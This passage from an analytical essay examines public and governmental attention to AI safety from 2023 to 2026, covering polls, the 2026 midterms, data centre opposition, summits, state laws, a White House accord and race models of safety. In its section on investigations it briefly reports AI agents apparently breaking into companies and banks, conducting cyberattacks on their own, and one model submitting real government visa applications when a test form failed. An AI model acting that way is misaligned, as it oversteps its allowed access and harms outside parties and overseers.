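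Fear for jobs may explain part of the recent rise in general concern. Young adults account for much of that rise, and Gallup (2026) found that they had become more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs and its overall impact. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. People worried about their jobs may therefore also give more pessimistic answers about rogue systems, and a single poll can't separate the two fears. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey regularly, which would let researchers compare the two over time.

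### What opposition to data centres is about

Data centres became the most visible target of discontent with AI in 2026, though most objections to them have little to do with what a model might do. When survey researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 adults in August to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% the effect on their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and the AI industry. The researchers reported these results in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

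A *New York Times* and Siena University poll of 1,503 likely voters in early September found more unease about AI itself. According to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026), 32% named water or the environment as their biggest worry about data centres, and 21% named the effect on local communities and resources. A general distrust or dislike of AI came third at 18%, and 10% named AI regulation. Together, the two surveys suggest that roughly an eighth to a quarter of the concern about data centres is concern about AI itself.

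That may be an underestimate, because many opponents don't know of a data centre near them. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) covered a June poll in which 49% of respondents supported a moratorium on new data centres and 16% opposed it. Only 8% of the people who opposed data centres knew of one near their home. Some of the others presumably feared that one would be built in their town. Others may have objected to AI more generally and opposed data centres because they are the part of it that a zoning board can refuse. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thinks wider anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centres, though he also warns against dismissing complaints about bills and water as irrational. He was speaking at a *Newsweek* event described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). At the same event, Republican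 pollster Brent Buchanan recalled focus groups in which people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance.

### The issue-attention cycle

Attention to a problem can fade even when people's opinion of it stays the same. In "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 essay about public interest in the environment, the American economist Anthony Downs argued that attention to many domestic problems follows a five-stage cycle, whether or not anyone solves them.

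In the pre-problem stage, a bad situation exists and some experts are alarmed, but most people have not noticed. AI safety was roughly at this stage before ChatGPT. The next stage is alarmed discovery, when dramatic events frighten the public and people feel confident that society can fix the problem quickly. The alarm of 2023 fits this well, since Pew recorded a 14-point jump in concern in eight months. The confidence fits governments better than the public. Officials collected promises from AI companies that year, while Gallup found that only 21% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

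In the third stage, people realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. American politicians reached this point by 2024, when senators recommended more federal support for AI research and investors enjoyed record share prices. The public had partly reached it by September 2026, judging by the CBS News poll, in which most people wanted AI to slow down but also wanted to beat China. In the fourth stage, interest gradually declines as people grow discouraged, get bored or find the subject too threatening to think about, and a newer problem usually takes its place. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI did more harm than good fell in 2024, which looks like the start of such a decline, but it had almost returned to its 2023 level by 2026, and Pew's measure barely fell.

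Downs's last stage is the post-problem stage, in which an issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. The institutions set up during the alarm often survive, and the issue keeps a higher profile than it had before the cycle began. Developers' safety frameworks would be an example, since they date from 2023 and outlasted that year's excitement. A defender of the theory could call all of 2026 one of these revivals, but that defence makes the theory hard to refute, because any new burst of interest would count in its favour.

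Downs's cycle is also hard to test because it describes attention, which is closer to salience than to public concern. Pew's data could therefore stay flat even if people thought about AI less often. Checking that would take a poll that had asked people to rank AI against other issues every year since 2023. On the available evidence, the early stages of the cycle describe AI fairly well, and the later ones describe officials better than the public.

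Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the cycle if it affected a minority of people, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful few, and no longer excited the public. He expected pollution to hold attention longer than most problems because people could see it, it threatened nearly everyone, and they could blame a small number of rich and powerful culprits. By 2026, AI had come to share some of these features with pollution. Data centres are easy to see, most people think job losses are likely, and a handful of well-known billionaires run the companies. Loss of control is much less visible, apart from the occasional spectacular incident. If Downs was right, jobs and data centres may hold public attention on AI for longer than fear of rogue systems alone would have.

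### How much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms

Before the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026, Pew Research Center asked registered voters how important each of 16 issues was to their vote (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, 2026). The economy came first, with 84% calling it very important. AI came eleventh with 44%, slightly behind gun policy and slightly ahead of the size of the federal government. Supporters of Democratic candidates were more likely to call AI very important (54%) than supporters of Republican candidates (34%).

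Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac University they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). This looks like far greater interest, but a question like this presents one issue without the others that compete with it for votes.

Surveys of people who voted disagree even more. In CNN's voter poll, 23% called AI and data centres crucial to their vote. About a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in the AP Voter Poll, according to an Associated Press report in Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). News organisations often share election surveys, so the two figures may not be independent. The AP poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic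 groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), though the article on economic policies puts the number at roughly 100,000. CBS News asked specifically about data centres, and whether they were a major factor, which is a lower bar than "crucial". Over half of voters said they were, according to its article *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal polled voters after the election, said AI was "literally the bottom option", with 1% naming it as what drove their vote. Mills's account doesn't give that poll's sample size or exact wording, so the poll deserves less weight than the others.

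NBC's exit poll, as reported in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), asked voters to choose the most important issue facing the country from six options. AI was not among them, so the poll could not have shown AI to be a priority. The economy came first with 39% and the state of democracy second with 33%.

| Question, in paraphrase | How voters could answer | Result for AI |
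|---|---|---|
| How important is each issue to your vote? | Rate each of 16 issues | 44% "very important" |
| Were AI data centres a major factor in your vote? | Rate each factor | Over half |
| Was AI a crucial factor in your vote? | Rate each factor | About a quarter |
| What drove your vote? | Name one option | 1% |
| What is the country's most important issue? | Pick one of six | Not offered |

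CNN's 23% and Cygnal's 1% can both be true because CNN let voters call several things crucial, while Cygnal allowed only one answer. In the AP Voter Poll, roughly nine in ten people rated the cost of living as at least a major influence on their vote. So out of 100 voters, 23 might call AI crucial, but 22 of those might say the cost of living or Donald Trump mattered more, leaving one who would name AI as what drove her vote. The same effect appears in polling on slowing AI development. In Anthropic's survey, only 27% put slowing development for safety among their top three ways to make AI benefit humanity. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, where people did not have to choose between measures, 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing.

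An issue also can't decide many votes if the candidates agree about it. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, according to Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser who spoke at the *Newsweek* event. A voter who cared a great deal about data centres might have seen little difference between the candidates and decided on something else. An issue can therefore influence what politicians promise even if few people say it drove their vote.

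There is some evidence that data centres changed how some people planned to vote. In YouGov's polling for *The Economist*, the share planning to vote Democratic rose from 54% to 61% between May and October among people living within about a mile of a data centre, compared with a rise from 53% to 55% nationwide (Mother Jones, *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves*, 2026). People living that close make up a small part of any national sample, so chance could account for much of the difference. The August survey of 1,000 adults also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. It is still unclear whether people changed their vote because of data centres or turned against data centres because Trump was promoting them.

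Voters viewed AI itself negatively. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do more to harm society than to help it, according to NDTV Profit. The AP Voter Poll put the figure at about 6 in 10, and CBS News (2026) also found that more voters expected harm than help. None of these questions separated concerns about safety from concerns about jobs or electricity bills.

### Ballot measures and the AI political funds

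On the same day, voters in towns and counties decided 41 local measures about data centres, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposed review requirement. Persily saw little difference between how Democratic and Republican areas voted. These places are not a random sample of the country, because opponents had organised in them. A ballot measure also covers one issue in isolation, so the result shows which side voters take but not how much they care. A developer that loses a vote in Ohio has to put its computers elsewhere, but the vote does not oblige it to test its models more carefully.

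The contest between two political funding networks had more to do with safety. Both worked through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) describes both networks. A developer paid for part of the campaign for AI safety, so that part is a poor measure of concern outside the industry.

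Leading the Future, which opposes regulation, had a higher win rate than Public First, but the comparison is misleading because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won (85%), with two races still undecided. Of the 17 candidates Public First backed, 10 won (59%), including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado.

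Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. A tracker run by the writer Molly White counted only $79 million of AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races. Some of the difference is money spent elsewhere, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future put into Florida's race for governor.

The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether Democratic voters wanted it. The loss still looked like a warning to other politicians who wanted to regulate AI. After the race, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's role,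 and he withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

Leading the Future's biggest loss in a competitive general election came in South Carolina, where it spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the count, on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a heavily Republican state. Andrews apparently thought the association with AI would hurt Graham, and it may have. But Republicans lost across the country that night, and prices and Trump's unpopularity strongly influenced voters, so we can't tell from one defeat how much AI contributed.

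Some candidates talked about the larger dangers. Jon Ossoff, who won his Senate race in Georgia decisively, accused technology billionaires of building bunkers while they warned that their own products could cause human extinction. Politicians who took money from opponents of regulation did not always adopt their donors' views. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican it had also helped, supported state AI regulation that the group's donors opposed.

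## How governments' attention to AI safety has moved since 2023

The agreements governments sign, the rules they impose and the investigations they open are better evidence of their attention to AI safety than campaign speeches, which commit politicians to little. By that measure, the case for a decline since 2023 is stronger for governments than for the public, especially in the United States in 2025.

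### The summit series

Governments have held four international summits on AI, and each ended with a written statement. The host chose each summit's theme, so part of the change from one summit to the next reflects what hosts such as France and India wanted.

| Summit | Stated purpose | What governments signed | Who declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Understanding and managing the risks of frontier AI | A declaration on those risks: 28 countries and the EU | No government that attended |
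| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | A leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU. A ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | Putting AI to use in the public interest | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI: about 60 countries | The United States and Britain |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Spreading the benefits of AI, especially to poorer countries | A declaration on AI's impact: more than 80 countries and international organisations | None of the leading AI powers |

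*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of one argument for catastrophic AI risk, describes Bletchley as a summit that British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened to address existential risks. In the summit's slightly milder declaration, signatories including the United States and China warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

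The Seoul summit had a broader agenda, but companies promised more there than at any other summit in the series. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, to name the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

Governments' attention moved away from safety at the Paris summit, where JD Vance, the US vice president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. The final statement dealt mainly with access, sustainability and work. The United States and Britain both refused to sign it, but Britain's refusal is not evidence of a loss of interest in safety, because its government complained that the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security.

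The Delhi summit's declaration drew the most signatures, including those of the United States, Britain and China, but security was one theme among several. The number of signatories had roughly tripled since Bletchley while the statements moved away from catastrophic risk, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how seriously governments took that risk. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on risks by experts from around the world, came out of the Bletchley summit and is still being published. Its second edition appeared shortly before the Delhi summit.

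### Washington and London change the subject

President Biden's executive order could compel developers to share their test results because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct private industry. Donald Trump repealed the order in January 2025, and by December 2026 no federal rule with the same legal force had replaced it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), written the month after the repeal, said that the US AI Safety Institute might close and that a Commerce Department proposal for reporting on models and computing power might stall for good. The institute stayed open, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain had already turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute that February, when ministers said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime,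 not bias or free speech.

The work of both bodies changed less than their new names suggest. Both kept testing models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons, the dangers that developers' own safety frameworks mostly cover. In July 2025 the British institute also launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their operators intend. The American body changed more, as its new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign regulation of American companies, so part of its work was now about competition. Britain still had no law for frontier developers when its institute was renamed, although the government had promised one in July 2024.

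Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the plan depended on judges, money and Congress. In 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would displace much of the states' legislation, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026). Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the framework's goals as protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use the technology, with no mention of catastrophic risk.

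By the following summer the administration was paying somewhat more attention to AI safety. A June order directed officials to develop a voluntary framework with frontier developers, as Jones Walker notes. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating what frontier models can do but chose not to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't judge how demanding that framework is.

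### Laws that went the other way

Meanwhile, Europe and several American states were passing laws that imposed duties on AI developers. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Those duties began in August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand information, order a developer to change or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

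In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at catastrophic risk, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025, he signed a lighter law, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires such developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it about a week after Trump's order against state laws. Illinois has since enacted its own law, SB 315.

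These laws have real force, but the Californian and New York ones let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that the laws of California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will keep setting the standard companies must meet, because Democrats in Congress generally want federal rules to add to state law rather than replace it.

### The White House accord

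On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside companies, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces its central terms. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and that stop them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
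2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

Nobody can enforce the accord. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Trump, asked whether it was binding, said it was "morally" so, and that he had called warnings about AI a hoax earlier that month. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. Its four layers also contain no promise to publish an auditor's findings or to stop work on a model that fails. In that respect they are weaker than the promises companies made in Seoul.

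Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited the conduct of Jensen Huang of Nvidia, one of the signatories, as proof that such executives can't regulate themselves. Her criticism involved chip sales to China, so it provides little evidence about whether internal controls on AI models work.

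Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended the accord as "a significant positive step" because the head of every major American developer had now accepted several layers of audit and review (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Zuckerberg had signed the accord himself, but his point about coverage was fair, since companies with very different attitudes to safety had signed the same text. The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

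The accord became easier to check in December, when dates were set after further talks. The companies agreed to have their internal teams and external auditors in place by the end of 2026, and the White House said the oversight committee would meet by 31 January 2027, as the Czech news site iDNES.cz reports in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Missing either date would carry no penalty.

### Investigations and incident reports

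The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has more power over developers than anyone has under the accord. It opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. Her source said the agency also planned to make senior executives testify.

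The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. A deception case arising from the inquiry would depend on whether a company described its safeguards accurately, so a company with weak safeguards might win if its marketing was honest. An unfairness case could challenge the safeguards themselves if they had harmed consumers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that, when the inquiry became public, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

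State prosecutors went further than the FTC. On the day it sent the subpoenas, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The suit concerned what the company had told users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Two other cases dealt directly with loss of control. Arizona opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other companies over AI agents that had apparently got into banks, and California sued OpenAI over reports that its models had carried out cyberattacks on their own. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa describes both, citing Reuters, in *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*.

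Trump created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its first case came within days and involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form during a test. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that Anthropic reported the episode itself and that the department processed none of the applications. In response, the task force told all developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm.

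That order was less compulsory than it sounded. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's charter proposed examining whether the law should require such reports, which implies that federal law did not yet require them. At the task force's first formal meeting, on 15 October, members commissioned a report on risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and on "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws or rules, as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The incident guidance that three federal agencies published the next day was also voluntary. The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to make its recommendations, and Clayton has said that it is considering mandatory reporting. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites, in an interview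 covered by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

The Justice Department's separate task force is mostly about security and competition. The 13 October memorandum that set it up lists its aims as keeping America's lead in AI and preventing misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Under the memorandum, officials are also to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". These stated aims do not include preventing loss of control over AI.

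### Congress before and after the midterms

Congress moved more slowly than the agencies. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that in early September senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, prompted largely by Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Less than three weeks later the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether a bill would appear before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

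Since the election, which gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, House members from both parties have founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to help write bills and to establish the causes when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House Democratic committee leaders have also asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The request isn't binding, but these leaders will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

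There is no shortage of bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) surveys them:

- The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican introduced in June and members of both parties have co-sponsored, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk".
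- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.

None of the three had become law by early December. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reported that the leaders of both companies had just repeated their calls for stricter rules, but the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could survive into final legislation. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto any that pass. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, was rewriting the bill to override only weaker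 state laws, but her Republican partner had not agreed to the changes.

The measures that advanced in November concerned electricity prices and China. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to move forward with a bill that includes protections for electricity customers against the cost of data centres. Leaders of both parties in the House backed adding limits on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers had not yet assembled a large majority for rules on what a developer must do before it releases a model.

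### Whether attention fell, moved or changed

Counting official mentions would be less subjective than weighing speeches against statutes, but the available counts don't separate safety from other AI topics. According to Stanford HAI's annual report for 2025, mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose 21%, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, the year when commentators declared the safety movement dead. Those totals include promises of new data centres as well as warnings about bioweapons.

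*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) does separate mentions of AI as a risk from mentions of AI in general, but it covers companies' annual reports. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk was 4.8% in 2022, 9.8% in 2023 and 41.2% in 2025. Businesses were evidently not losing interest, though the risk they meant may have been a competitor's chatbot or a lawsuit. Neither count measures how often officials talked about the dangers that matter for premise 1.

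Laws are clearer evidence of governments' attention, but they can lag behind it. EU governments and legislators settled most of the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models in December 2023, so the Commission's new powers in 2026 partly reflect attention from 2023. The California and New York laws are better evidence of fresh interest, since both passed after the federal government had turned away from the issue. Attention in the United States moved from the federal government to the states, but in a weaker form, because California's SB 53 requires less than the bill Newsom had vetoed.

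Governments also changed which AI issues they focused on, but that does not always mean they paid less attention to safety. Testing whether a model can help build a bioweapon is safety work, whatever the institute doing it is called. But chip controls and competition with China can take up a government's time without making any developer more careful.

Premise 1 is true of the US federal government from January 2025 until the middle of 2026. It is false of governments as a whole since 2023, because developers had more legal duties at the end of 2026 than they had in 2023. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, during the federal lull and less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

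## How outside concern could change what a developer does

The timing of Anthropic's decision matters only if a change of mood in Washington can affect a company's decisions. Under premise 2 it can, and under premise 3 competitive pressure prevails when concern weakens. Economists developed versions of both ideas for polluting factories and patent races long before anyone applied them to AI.

### Five routes from concern to conduct

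Concern about AI safety puts no pressure on a developer until somebody acts on it. Customers can leave, governments can threaten regulation, courts can award damages, investors can withhold money, and staff can resign or turn down job offers.

Customers can push developers toward safety only if they want safer products and can tell which ones are safer. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, doubted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that most buyers of AI could tell. A firm that pays for access to a model can't check its safety, much as a passenger can't check an aircraft's software. Buyers could wait to see which products fail, but that doesn't help when nobody can undo the failure. Many of the people at risk also aren't customers. A company that uses a model to write code loses nothing when a stranger uses the same model to plan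 a cyberattack, so even a well-informed customer may not pay extra to prevent it.

The threat of regulation works only if officials are willing and able to act, and the developer believes its own behaviour will affect whether they do. Public worry helps mainly if it could sway votes. The threat also fails if the developer can escape the rule by moving abroad, and Askell and colleagues thought AI companies could generally relocate easily. Some companies may even want the rule. Innes and Sam (2008), writing about pollution, point out that a firm might voluntarily cut its emissions to bring on stricter standards that burden its rivals more.

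Liability depends least on public concern, since a court can award damages for a harm that nobody had worried about. But a claimant has to trace the harm to a particular developer, and the developer has to be able to pay. The threat of a lawsuit is weakest against the largest risks, because a company worth $100 billion can lose no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $100 billion one.

Investors mostly relay pressure that starts elsewhere. They value a company less if they expect it to lose customers, pay fines or face a ban, and they need honest information about its safeguards to judge those risks. An investor who plans to sell before anything goes wrong has little reason to ask for that information.

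Staff have the best information, because they can see whether a company runs the tests it describes in public. They have leverage if they are hard to replace and enough of them care. The objections that preceded Greg Brockman's withdrawn donation are an example, although they were about campaign money, not safeguards. Staff who resign in protest give up more than those who object and stay. They are often the ones who argued for caution, so the company may be less careful once they have gone.

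These routes depend on different kinds of concern. When the federal government lost interest in AI safety in 2025, developers faced less threat of federal law, but customers, courts and staff had as much power over them as before.

### Regulating yourself to keep the law away

In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), people campaign for a law only if they expect it to be worth more to them than the time, money and organisation the campaign takes. Suppose a campaign against a group of factories would cost local residents $10 million, and the resulting law would be worth $30 million to them. They will campaign. But if the factories first make voluntary cuts in pollution worth $21 million to the residents, a law would add only another $9 million, so the residents won't campaign.

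The factories head off a law by making the residents better off, whereas a business that wants to keep a competitor out of its market usually tries to worsen the competitor's prospects. The factories spend more on pollution control than they would if no law threatened them, but only enough to make campaigning for one not worthwhile for the residents. The residents therefore get less than a law would have given them.

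When more people are worried and organised, a campaign for a law is easier to start, and firms have to do more to prevent it. If the threat recedes, firms lose their reason for the extra spending, which is the mechanism premise 3 needs. They also lose that reason if a law becomes certain, because voluntary effort can no longer prevent it. They then have to do what the law requires, which may be more or less than they were doing before.

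To test the theory, Maxwell and colleagues studied American firms' releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases when membership rose. This is evidence that companies respond to organised concern, but it doesn't show that they were responding to the threat of regulation. People who join conservation groups may also boycott polluters or sue them, and Innes and Sam list both boycotts and liability among the possible motives for voluntary cuts. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon mentions another possibility, that pollution is a symptom of waste and a factory can save money by reducing it, but this alone would not explain why cuts followed a rise in membership.

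The finding may not carry over fully to AI, because residents and officials can measure a toxic release in pounds but have no such unit for the danger of a model. It is also unclear whether a voluntary agreement with the government is a sign of pressure. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) argues that such agreements may be "weak tools" that governments use when political opposition has blocked something stronger. The companies may have signed the White House accord of September 2026 to head off the bills then before Congress, or the administration may have offered it because it was unwilling to impose binding rules.

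### A race in which safety costs time

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has five parts:

- Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of precaution, q, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest capability minus q wins, so every precaution slows a team down.
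- The winner's AI works with probability q and causes a disaster with probability 1 − q.
- A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The parameter μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

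In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All n teams choose the same q, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts q by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth q × e to it, so it gains εqe/μ. But if it was going to win anyway, a disaster is now more likely, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

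q = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions. More teams or more enmity means a lower q. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
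|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models states competing over a dangerous military technology. In the model, revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects. A leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a leader who sees that everyone else is far behind can be more careful. Information therefore sometimes reduces the risk. With two teams, and both μ and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if they know each other's too.

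The rule about the number of teams also has an exception. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. If skill matters a lot (μ = 5) and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

The model has one race, one winner and one kind of disaster, so its percentages are not forecasts. It also assumes that being first is very valuable. Askell and colleagues note that companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They add that if these benefits outweigh the advantage of being first, developers have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

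Nor does the model contain any customers, courts or voters. In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, a reader suggested adding a government regulator. One simple way, which is not in the original paper, is to make a team that causes a disaster suffer an additional loss, L, measured against a prize of 1. When nobody knows any capability, the balance of gain and cost then becomes:

q = (L + μ(1 + L)/n) / (e + L)

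With five teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 27% if L is 0.5, and to 10% if L is 1. Outside concern that imposed such a large penalty for accidents would restrain even bitter rivals, but they would cut corners again if the concern faded. The penalty also deters a team only if both the team and someone to impose it would survive the accident, so it could work for a serious accident but not for human extinction.

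### What a six-week delay is worth

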